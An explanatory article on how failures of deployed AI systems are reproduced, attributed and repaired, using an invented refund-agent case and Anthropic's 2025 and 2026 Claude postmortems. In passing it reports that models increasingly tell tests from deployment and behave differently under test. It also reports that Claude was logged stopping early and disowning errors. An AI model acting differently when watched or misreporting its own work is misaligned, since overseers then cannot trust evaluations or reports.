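# Reproducing, explaining and repairing failures of deployed AI systems when the parties' interests conflict

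## What it means to reproduce, explain and repair an AI failure

Deployed AI systems now answer customers, write software, drive cars and move money, and they sometimes fail. A failure is behaviour that departs from what was intended, as judged by a stated party or under a stated rule. After a failure, someone has to make it happen again, find the cause, change the system and show that the change worked. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software, but machine learning makes every step harder. The parties with a stake in the result also want different things from it and rarely hold the same evidence. They include the company that built the system, the business that runs it, the person who lost money or got hurt, and the official who decides whether the system may stay in use.

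### A refund to the wrong customer

In an invented example, an online shop that sells kitchen goods runs a support agent, which is a language model that can call tools and act on the results. This agent has one tool that searches customer records and another that issues refunds. The shop bought the agent from a vendor, which rents the model from a model company. The vendor's harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory.

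Anne Keller writes that her £64 kettle arrived cracked. The agent searches for "Keller" and gets two rows. It picks the first, which belongs to Andrew Keller, and refunds £64 to his card. It then tells Anne that the money is on its way to the card ending 4471. That isn't her card, but she doesn't check the digits, and nobody notices the mistake until her statement arrives three weeks later without the refund.

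This is a failure by the shop's own rule that money goes back to whoever paid. It is also an incident, an event in which a failure harmed someone or could have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) instead adopts the OECD's definitions, which reserve "incident" for actual harm and call an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". Anyone with an interest in the failure is a stakeholder. The best evidence about the failure is the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and internal messages from that run.

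### Three ways to make it happen again

The vendor's engineer starts by pasting Anne's message into the agent again. This time the agent asks for an order number, finds the right Keller and refunds the right card. Chawla and Koul (2026) explain in *Chronicle* why a rerun seldom repeats the original. A model's arithmetic is not bit-for-bit repeatable even with randomness turned off, tools read records that have since changed, and retries change how many times a step runs.

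Exact replay re-executes a run so that each step gives the same output as in the recording. It avoids this problem by not calling the model again. Chawla and Koul's tool saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision, then returns the saved outputs in order. If the record is complete, replay establishes what the model received and returned, and what the ordinary code between those calls did with it. Replay also allows an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one element of the replayed run to see whether the outcome changes. For example, the engineer can keep the model's recorded request to pay Andrew and run a new refund tool on it live to see whether the payment still goes out.

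Chawla and Koul did this with six recorded incidents. In one, an agent had taken the refund amount from the order's identification number. In all six cases, the old tool failed their test and the corrected one passed. However, the models in the recordings were simulated, and each recording covers only one input. Chawla and Koul also planted 192 small faults in the corrected tools. No test built from the recordings could detect 110 of them, because the recorded input either never reached the faulty code or produced the same decision despite the fault.

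A trace also can't show what a changed system would do after it departs from the recorded run. Suppose the vendor considers a new rule that refuses the refund if a search returns more than one customer and lets the agent try again. The old trace shows what would happen up to the refusal. It then records a payment to Andrew, but the new rule would have blocked that call, and there is no record of what the model would do next. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that a sufficiently detailed log determines a changed system's run up to its first deviation from the record. If the agent continues past that point, the engineer usually needs fresh runs or has to settle for bounds. In the paper's experiment with a command-line agent, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide the case for either of two such retry rules, but rerunning just the blocked cases from saved states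 was. Even the part of a trace before the deviation is good evidence only if nothing else has changed, and an unannounced change to a tool, or to the model behind a fixed name, is enough to make it unreliable.

Statistical reproduction means running the same scenario repeatedly and observing the failure at a measured rate. Suppose the engineer restores the customer database to its old state, sends Anne's message 200 times and gets the wrong Keller four times. This shows that the system is prone to the failure under these conditions, and the 2% rate is a baseline for judging any repair. It doesn't show what happened in Anne's own run. These rates are worth measuring because agents are so inconsistent. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which uses a set of tasks built from scientific software, reports that 28.0% of model-task pairings produced both a success and a failure within the first three attempts.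 *PreAct* (2026), which studies agents that operate computers and phones, describes three failures that were each tested five more times. One recurred in all five repeats, another in four and the third in two.

If the trace is gone, the engineer has to rely on scenario reconstruction, which means rebuilding or simulating the situation in which the failure occurred. The engineer invents two Kellers, fills a test database and watches what the system does. A wrong refund in the test proves that the system can fail in this way. How well it supports the conclusion that the system did so on the day depends on how faithful the reconstruction is. Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators ask for the exact model and system version, the runtime settings, the harness code and the state of each tool before, during and after the event. They need this much detail because even the order in which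 the search tool sorted its rows that week could determine whether the failure recurs.

Reproducing, explaining or repairing a failure does not automatically produce evidence that a court would accept. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathered 23 experts' views on reporting attacks on AI agents. It distinguishes reproducing an incident from proving it forensically, which requires records that nobody could have altered afterwards. It adds that because these incidents involve interactions between people and agents, there may be no single truth of what happened. For example, Anne thought she had identified herself, but the shop may think she was vague.

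### Why nobody can point to the faulty line

With an ordinary program, the engineer would now look for the mistake. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), a study of people who build image-recognition models, uses the software engineer's distinction between a failure, which is the visible wrong behaviour, and a bug, which is its root cause and the place to correct it. Some bugs in learned systems are familiar, such as code that feeds images to a model in the wrong format. Others lie in the choice of training data, network structure or training procedure, and the code still runs correctly. Models for telling harmless moles from malignant ones seemed correctly built and did well in development, but in practice they were inaccurate on dark skin because of biases in the data. In the refund case, training produced a very large set of numbers that together make the upper row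 slightly too likely a choice, and the error does not lie in any single one of them.

Sampling makes failures even harder to reproduce. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and draws from them, so the same test can pass and then fail on unchanged software. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that developers may then be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky draw or an oddity in the environment. There is often no single right answer to compare against, since several quite different replies to Anne would have been fine. Failures also usually happen without a crash. A conventional program tends to raise an error near the fault, while an agent can go wrong at an early step and continue for dozens more before anything looks odd, if anything ever does. In an airline-service test, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026)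 found that runs which broke the airline's policy produced no tool errors.

The system also changes during the inquiry, as model companies replace models, the vendor updates its tools, and customers join and leave. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat evidence of reliability as expired when the model, the data it draws on or its tools change.

Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they judged a model's readiness subjectively, with no standard process. Most did not know the research literature on debugging models.

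### From cause to repair

Attribution means finding which components, steps, decisions or parties caused the failure, and there are often several. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and the refund has one of each. The system factor was that the refund tool accepted any card on file without checking it against an order. The contextual factor was that two customers shared a surname. The cognitive error was that the model passed over the second row, though by "cognitive error" they mean only a visible flaw in behaviour and make no claim about a mind. Pan and colleagues describe a failure that is even harder to attribute. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician accepts it, but no component seems to have failed in isolation.

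Interventions help separate the possible causes. If the engineer swaps the two rows and the wrong refunds stop, their position in the list caused the error. If another company's model makes the same error just as often, the cause may lie in the harness or the tools. *PreAct* describes four tasks that failed with every random seed and with models from two companies because of how the screens worked; for instance, a status bar gave out-of-date readings. The model's written reasoning may also offer clues, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that led to the action. The cause also matters commercially, because the refund tool belongs to the vendor, the customer records to the shop and the model to the model company.

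An explanation puts the attribution into a form that a particular person can use. A repair is a change to weights, prompt, code, data or operating rules, meant to stop the failure from happening again. The vendor could add a sentence to the prompt, make the refund tool check the card against the order, or have staff approve any refund where two names match. Any of these can cause a regression, meaning that something that worked before the change fails after it.

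None of them gives Anne her £64. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists the lack of an effective remedy as a separate failure. Affected people often can't undo the agent's action, correct the outcome or get meaningful redress. An engineer can close the ticket without resolving any of these problems.

The shop next wants assurance, which is evidence given to a stated party that the system is now reliable enough for a stated use. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions and documented evidence, none of which "We fixed it" provides.

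### How many runs are enough

Suppose the wrong refund happens with probability p on each run. The chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, that quantity has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 2%, the formula gives 148.3, which rounds up to 149 runs. A failure that occurs one time in ten needs 29 runs, one in a thousand needs 2,995, and one in ten thousand needs 29,956. Small tests therefore tend to miss rare failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) made a tool fail at random at set rates, with at most 50 trials in each test cell. All 90 cells with rates of one in a thousand or lower recorded zero failures.

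After a repair, the same equation can be used to find how large p could still be when n runs have produced no failure. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, solve it for small drug trials. With 95% confidence, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, this is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation for samples above 30. For ten runs without a failure it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. For 150 runs, both are about 2%. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) also uses 150 conversations as the point at which an agent's developers have probably seen nearly all the situations that matter.

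If the shop makes 40,000 refunds a year, the 2% limit from 150 clean runs still allows for up to 800 wrong refunds. If even one of the 150 runs fails, the rule no longer applies and the limit rises to about 3.1%.

The arithmetic assumes that runs are independent, but often they aren't. All the cells at a given rate shared one random seed, so the 90 empty cells above were probably closer to three independent runs, each repeated thirty times. Records from real use have a similar problem. Pan and colleagues reanalysed two years of California road-test data on how often self-driving cars dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Once the standard error was widened from 0.011 to 0.016 to allow for this, Waymo's apparent improvement, a slope of −0.021, was no longer distinguishable from zero.

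The arithmetic also assumes that the reruns match the conditions of real use, and they can mislead badly when they don't. Sending Anne's message 149 times measures the failure rate only for that message, but other customers send different requests, and some tasks are much harder than others. The airline agent in *Reason Less, Verify More* succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts and succeeded five times out of five on 8.0% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 0.2%. The runs therefore have to sample the real mix of requests, and in *Bellman Language Models* the count restarts whenever that mix changes. It has also become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A clean test record is weaker evidence if a model behaves differently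 under test.

The team also has to fix n in advance, because if it keeps adjusting and retesting until it gets 150 clean runs, it may get them by luck. It has to be able to detect the failures too. If its checks catch only half of the wrong refunds, the true limit is 6/n. Customer complaints alone don't make up for weak checks, because their number has to be compared with the number of refunds. Twelve complaints in 500 refunds is a much higher rate than twelve in 50,000, and Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely include the total number of cases.

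### Who wants what explained

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI and autonomous systems and asked what they needed to know about those systems. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. Those who wanted more asked about the training data more often than about the inner workings, and cared as much about how a system fails and misleads as about how it works. Lawyers wanted to know a system's biases, assumptions and limits. Trainers wanted plenty of borderline cases. System evaluators wanted access to the developers when the system behaved bizarrely. Many preferred to explore the system themselves, or talk to an engineer they trusted, rather than read a prepared explanation.

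The study is a decent guide to what professionals want, and some of its results count against assigning one type of explanation to each type of person, since most of the interviewees had held several roles. But all 18 had postgraduate degrees, many had worked on military systems, and none was interviewed as someone a system had harmed. For affected people and regulators, Hoffman and colleagues rely on earlier, largely speculative proposals that affected people need to judge whether they were treated fairly and regulators need a trail of decisions to audit. The available tools also favor professionals. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) finds that work on agents' traces has mostly served developers, with little for end users.

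The table applies this to the refund. The second column draws on Hoffman and colleagues, and the third on Ezell and colleagues, where they cover the party in that row. The other entries follow from the example.

| Stakeholder | Wants explained | Holds | Where interests collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (the model company) | Whether the model or the harness around it is at fault | Weights, version history, serving settings, perhaps call logs | Guards details that others need in order to check its account |
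| Agent developer (the vendor) | Which step went wrong and which change will stop it | Harness code, prompts, traces | Wants a quick patch; treats its prompts as trade secrets |
| Operator (the shop) | How often this happens and whether the agent can stay on | Customer and payment records, complaints | Wants service back before anyone has copied the evidence |
| User and injured person (Anne) | Why her money went elsewhere, and how to get it | Her messages and her card statement | Needs a trace that contains Andrew's data |
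| Bystander (Andrew) | Why money came and went, and who saw his details | His own statement | Loses privacy with each inspection |
| Other users | Whether the new check will refuse them | Their own dealings with the agent | May pay for Anne's protection with refusals |
| Insurer | The likely loss and how uncertain it is | The policy, claims from other firms | Wants full logs that could raise the shop's premium |
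| Regulator or court | The chain of events and who answers for it | Whatever it can compel others to hand over | Needs disclosure that the vendor and model company resist |

The first conflict is between fixing the agent quickly and preserving evidence of the failure. The shop wants the agent fixed tonight, but if the vendor edits the prompt and updates the harness in place, the system that failed will no longer exist, and any later test will have to use a reconstruction. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated material in an agent's working context may not persist after the run. Routine deletion also removes evidence. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they kept nothing. European law sets minimum retention periods for some systems. Anne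 noticed after three weeks, so a 30-day limit would leave about nine days to copy the records. The vendor could switch off the refund tool and copy everything before changing anything else, though the shop would then go some hours without automatic refunds.

The trace Anne needs also contains Andrew's name, card digits and perhaps his orders, which creates a privacy problem. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller ones on request. That seems sensible, but redaction can remove the cause along with the personal data. If the second customer's name is blanked out, nobody can see that the two names were alike.

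Secrecy is harder to bargain over because, as Ezell and colleagues observe, developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Developers also have a reasonable argument for secrecy. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who provokes an incident solely so that the compulsory report will expose a rival's confidential information, and they note that fear of exposure can lead firms to report less. Their counterexample is European aviation, which makes reporting compulsory but removes identifying details and does not punish people for reporting.

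A repair can help some customers and harm others. Suppose the vendor changes the refund tool to send money only to the card that paid for the order. In a thousand test refunds, wrong payments fall from twenty to none, but the tool refuses thirty honest customers whose cards have since expired. The change reduces the shop's losses and would have protected Anne, while leaving those thirty worse off. A single failure rate hides this, so the vendor has to count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately for each group of customers, before and after the change.

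## Claude's drops in quality in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has twice published a postmortem (an engineering account of a failure and its causes) after users complained that Claude had got worse. Both times it found real faults, but finding them took weeks. A language model sometimes answers badly even when everything is working, so a single bad answer could not prove there was a fault. The engineers had to find a change in the rate of bad answers across millions of users while several faults overlapped.

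### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Claude runs on three makes of chip, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or Amazon's and Google's clouds. Users began reporting poor responses in early August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic blamed faults in this serving infrastructure and denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand.

On 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load, which accidentally misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server would probably return to it with the next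 message. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some had long runs of misrouted messages, while others saw nothing wrong.

On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, an optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The problem lasted until 28 August on Opus 4 and 4.1 and until 2 September on Sonnet 4. Unexpected characters are easy to test for, and Anthropic now checks for them before it deploys a change.

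Anthropic's first public notice of trouble covered 56.5 hours of degraded service on Opus 4.1 over the same dates. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison found the notice notable because complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. That reputation makes it harder for a company to recognise true complaints.

### The compiler bug

The remaining fault was in the last step of text generation, which randomly picks the next token. To avoid nonsense, the software picks from only the most likely tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. This requires ranking the tokens, and because the model is spread over tens of chips, the chips have to coordinate the ranking.

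In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that on TPUs the most likely token was sometimes missing from the ranking when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

They later traced the vanishing token to a mismatch in precision. The model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, but the TPU's processor works natively in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, may convert some operations to 32 bits and leave others in 16. In a simplified version of the problem, the likeliest token has a probability of 0.4010, which rounds to about 0.4004 in 16 bits. If one operation finds the maximum in 32 bits and another compares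 the 16-bit values with it, the likeliest token's rounded value is below the maximum, so the token drops out.

By 11 August 2025 the engineers had a minimal program that reproduced the mismatch. On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) they deployed new sampling code that fixed it and removed the December workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens. Its errors are supposed to affect only the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

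The bug was very hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Results depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic does not explain why, but compilers combine and rearrange neighbouring operations, so adding a step to inspect a value can produce a different program without the bug. The same code also gave correct results on ordinary processors. The engineers eventually isolated the bug in a small test program and sent it to the people who developed the algorithm.

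Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. Users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so Anthropic withdrew the code there on 12 September. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, despite what they call extensive investigation, but they withdrew the code there too. This was sensible, because withdrawing the code had little downside and a missed bug would have kept spoiling answers. Sonnet 4 had also suffered from misrouting and corrupted tokens in the same period, so nobody can tell from users' complaints whether the compiler bug had affected it too. Anthropic also switched to an exact top-k operation, which fixes the bug on any model it had affected, after finding that the exact operation was no longer much slower.

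Anthropic was more confident in its public notices than its evidence justified. On 9 September it announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two bugs. Judging by the dates and models, one was the compiler bug, and Anthropic stated as fact that this bug had affected Sonnet 4. Three days later it also listed Opus 3, which had still been running the faulty code when Anthropic announced the fix. In its postmortem of 17 September, Anthropic said only that it believed Sonnet 4 could have been affected.

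### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic checks its changes with benchmarks and spot checks and releases them to small groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bad token in the middle of a task may not change the final score. Low failure rates are also hard to distinguish from chance variation. If 4 of 500 benchmark questions (0.8%) go to the wrong server and Claude fails all of them, the score falls by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a score of around 80%. A benchmark that bypasses the live routing would not detect misrouting at all, and Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

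The alternative was to read the conversations that had gone wrong, but Anthropic's privacy and security rules limit how and when engineers can do that, especially if the user has not sent the conversation in as feedback. The engineers therefore had many complaints but few examples they could use to reproduce the failures. The rules protect the unreleased code and private correspondence that people paste into these systems, and most of the conversations an engineer would have to search contain no failure. Users can submit conversations themselves, but only those who notice a problem will do so. Anthropic promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, but did not describe how they would work.

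### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, mostly about Claude Code, which reads, edits and runs code on a developer's machine. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes did not affect customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

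On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it acts. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and gave slightly less intelligent results. Claude Code displayed a dialog explaining the change, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

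Whether this counts as a failure depends on who is judging, because the software did what Anthropic intended but gave users worse code. In the same postmortem, Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. That may well be true of the models themselves, but people use them through a harness, and there Anthropic knowingly gave up a little quality for speed.

The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the whole conversation with each request, including Claude's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic caches a processed copy to avoid processing it all again. After an hour of inactivity the cached copy is gone, and the next message requires the whole conversation to be reprocessed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* recounts an extreme case described by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. A user who returns to a conversation of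 900,000 tokens could use a significant part of their usage allowance on a single message. The engineers decided to reduce this usage by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back.

Instead, every request for the rest of the session made the server discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the reasoning from the current turn was lost too. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why users' allowances ran out so quickly. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

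On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions it sends with each request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Broader tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

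### How the engineers traced them

Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. According to the postmortem, the deletion bug was hard to reproduce partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An internal experiment with message queues made it even harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so even tests of the public version didn't reveal it. The faulty code had already passed human and automated review and several layers of automated tests. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

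Some people regularly use idle sessions like these, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones. A tester who opens a fresh session for every trial could run thousands of trials without triggering the bug.

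The engineers found the problem with the word limit by ablation, which means removing lines from the system prompt to see the effect of each. If scores rise when a line is removed, that line was lowering them in combination with the rest of the prompt. Removing one line at a time misses the damage when either of two lines is enough to cause it, because the other line is still there. The method does work when the damage needs both lines, and Anthropic reports that the word limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. The company doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. Anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will also find a few drops by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

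Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the deletion bug. Given all the relevant repositories, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. A capable enough reader could therefore have spotted the bug in the code, and Anthropic is now giving its reviewer more repositories to consult. The test is weaker evidence that such a review would have stopped the bug in March, because Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug, the engineers already knew which changes to check, and the postmortem does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

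### What users found in their own logs

Some users had been investigating the decline themselves. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub, the site where Claude Code's users report bugs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that her team had "data mined months of logs". Claude itself wrote the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), using data from the engineer Ben Vanik. The analysis covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April.

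The clearest finding is that Claude began reading fewer files for each edit it made. It read 6.6 files per edit in the first two weeks and 2.0 by mid-March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

The analysis blamed a loss of reasoning, which Anthropic had then hidden. Between 5 and 12 March, Claude Code gradually stopped recording readable reasoning in users' logs, leaving only a block of characters called a signature. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* says the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic holds the key. The analysis used the signature's length to estimate the reasoning's length, since the two had correlated at 0.97 in 7,146 blocks where both were available. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early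 February to 720 in late February, and it was around 600 after the logs stopped showing the reasoning.

Cherny replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. He pointed instead to the lower effort default and to "adaptive thinking", introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which lets the model set the length of its reasoning on each turn. The analysis's dates support his claim about hiding the reasoning, because most of the estimated fall happened before the hiding began.

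Later the same day, Cherny read five transcripts that another user had submitted. In a second comment, posted as bcherny, he reported that they had all used high effort, so the default effort setting had not caused the problem. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. The user tried this and soon reported similarly poor results. Other users asked why Cherny had closed Laurenzo's complaint if there was a bug after all.

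The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking as a cause. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an unsigned engineering blog, suggests that the deletion bug may have been responsible, since outsiders cannot tell a session that lost its earlier reasoning from one that never had any. That is doubtful, because Cherny had the company's own records and reported that the model had produced no reasoning on those turns.

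InfoQ concluded that Laurenzo's symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic found, though it noted that the postmortem does not verify every claim. The dates support a weaker conclusion. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only about a week of the deletion bug and stop before the word limit was introduced. Claude had already fallen to 2.8 reads per edit by the week of 16 February, two weeks before the earliest change in the postmortem. The arrival of Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking fits that timing better, but a change in the team's own work might fit it too. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. The percentages above also imply that the good period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one.

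Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude stopping early or disowning errors, and it was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. The contrast is less striking than it looks, because the script was unnecessary in the earlier period, according to the analysis, and so may not have been running then. The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently for this team, but much weaker evidence of why.

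### What each side could see

In their own sessions, users could see every file Claude opened and every edit it made, but not its full reasoning, Anthropic's server settings or other people's sessions. They had to guess at causes from Claude's behaviour. Anthropic knew what it had changed and when, and its telemetry recorded the effort setting on each request, but it did not have the conversations unless users chose to share them. Cherny asked people who complained to use the /bug command, which sends staff the conversation but nothing else from the user's code. In the 2026 postmortem, Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the problems.

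That help comes mostly from people who are watching Claude work. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality goes unnoticed until several tasks later, when it is much harder to trace.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company denied degrading its models to meet demand. Vanik's logs offer little support for the simplest version of the theory, that Claude reasons less during American working hours. After the reasoning was hidden, the estimated amount was about 18% lower outside those hours than during them. The analysis still concluded that reasoning varied with load, but the hour with the highest estimate had only 13 blocks of data. The postmortems can't settle the question either, because Anthropic hasn't published the load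 and cost figures behind its choices.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec put the drop in Claude's code quality at 47%, counting defects, security issues and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% is the effect of one prompt line on one evaluation, so the figures don't contradict each other. Unlike the 2025 postmortem, which gave percentages, the 2026 one doesn't estimate how many users each fault affected. Some users told reporters they felt "gaslit" by the early replies. A consultant quoted by LeadDev welcomed the postmortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

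Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. This restored some of the allowance the deletion bug had used up, but didn't make up for the time people had spent correcting bad code. Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. In the analysis, Vanik had instead asked for a count of the reasoning tokens behind each response, so that users could tell when Claude had answered without reasoning, even if Anthropic kept the reasoning itself hidden.

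## Getting identical outputs from a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the software makes no random choices and the servers have no fault like Anthropic's compiler bug. Anyone who wants to repeat a failure exactly by rerunning the model has to remove this variation first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains where it comes from and how to remove it.

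### Eighty answers to one prompt

The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, with the temperature at zero. It got 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the lab replaced some of the programs that do the model's arithmetic, all 1,000 completions were the same.

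At each step, the model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token. The software divides each logit z by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the token with the highest logit. At temperature zero, the software always picks that token and makes no random draw. The requests returned different text, so their logits must have differed.

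They differ because computers round numbers. Suppose a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰. The exact sum has 22 digits, but an ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16, so the 0.1 is lost and the answer is 0. If the program does the subtraction first, the answer is 0.1. In computer arithmetic, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

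The order of arithmetic operations in a language model usually affects only the last digits of the results, but this can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer in which one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, reversing the ranking of two tokens. That is the smallest possible change at that size in the 16-bit format used. Once one token differs, the rest of the text usually does too, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of 350 requests run one at a time with their outputs under ordinary load. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs had almost no matching stretch after the first difference.

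### How other users change the answer

To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size rises and falls with traffic. The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that divide the work among a chip's cores. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two cores, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, both cores are busy anyway, so each adds up whole requests in the order ((a + b) + c) + d, which can round to a different result.

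A language model can answer the same request differently mainly because the server processes it in a batch with other requests, and the batch varies. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the common explanation, parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same bits each time, but one row came out differently when the chip processed it alone rather than with 2,047 others. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore give the same answers, but users don't control what other people send. Batching is not quite the only cause, because Qi and colleagues found that, on one type of chip, a default attention kernel gave varying answers even to a request processed alone.

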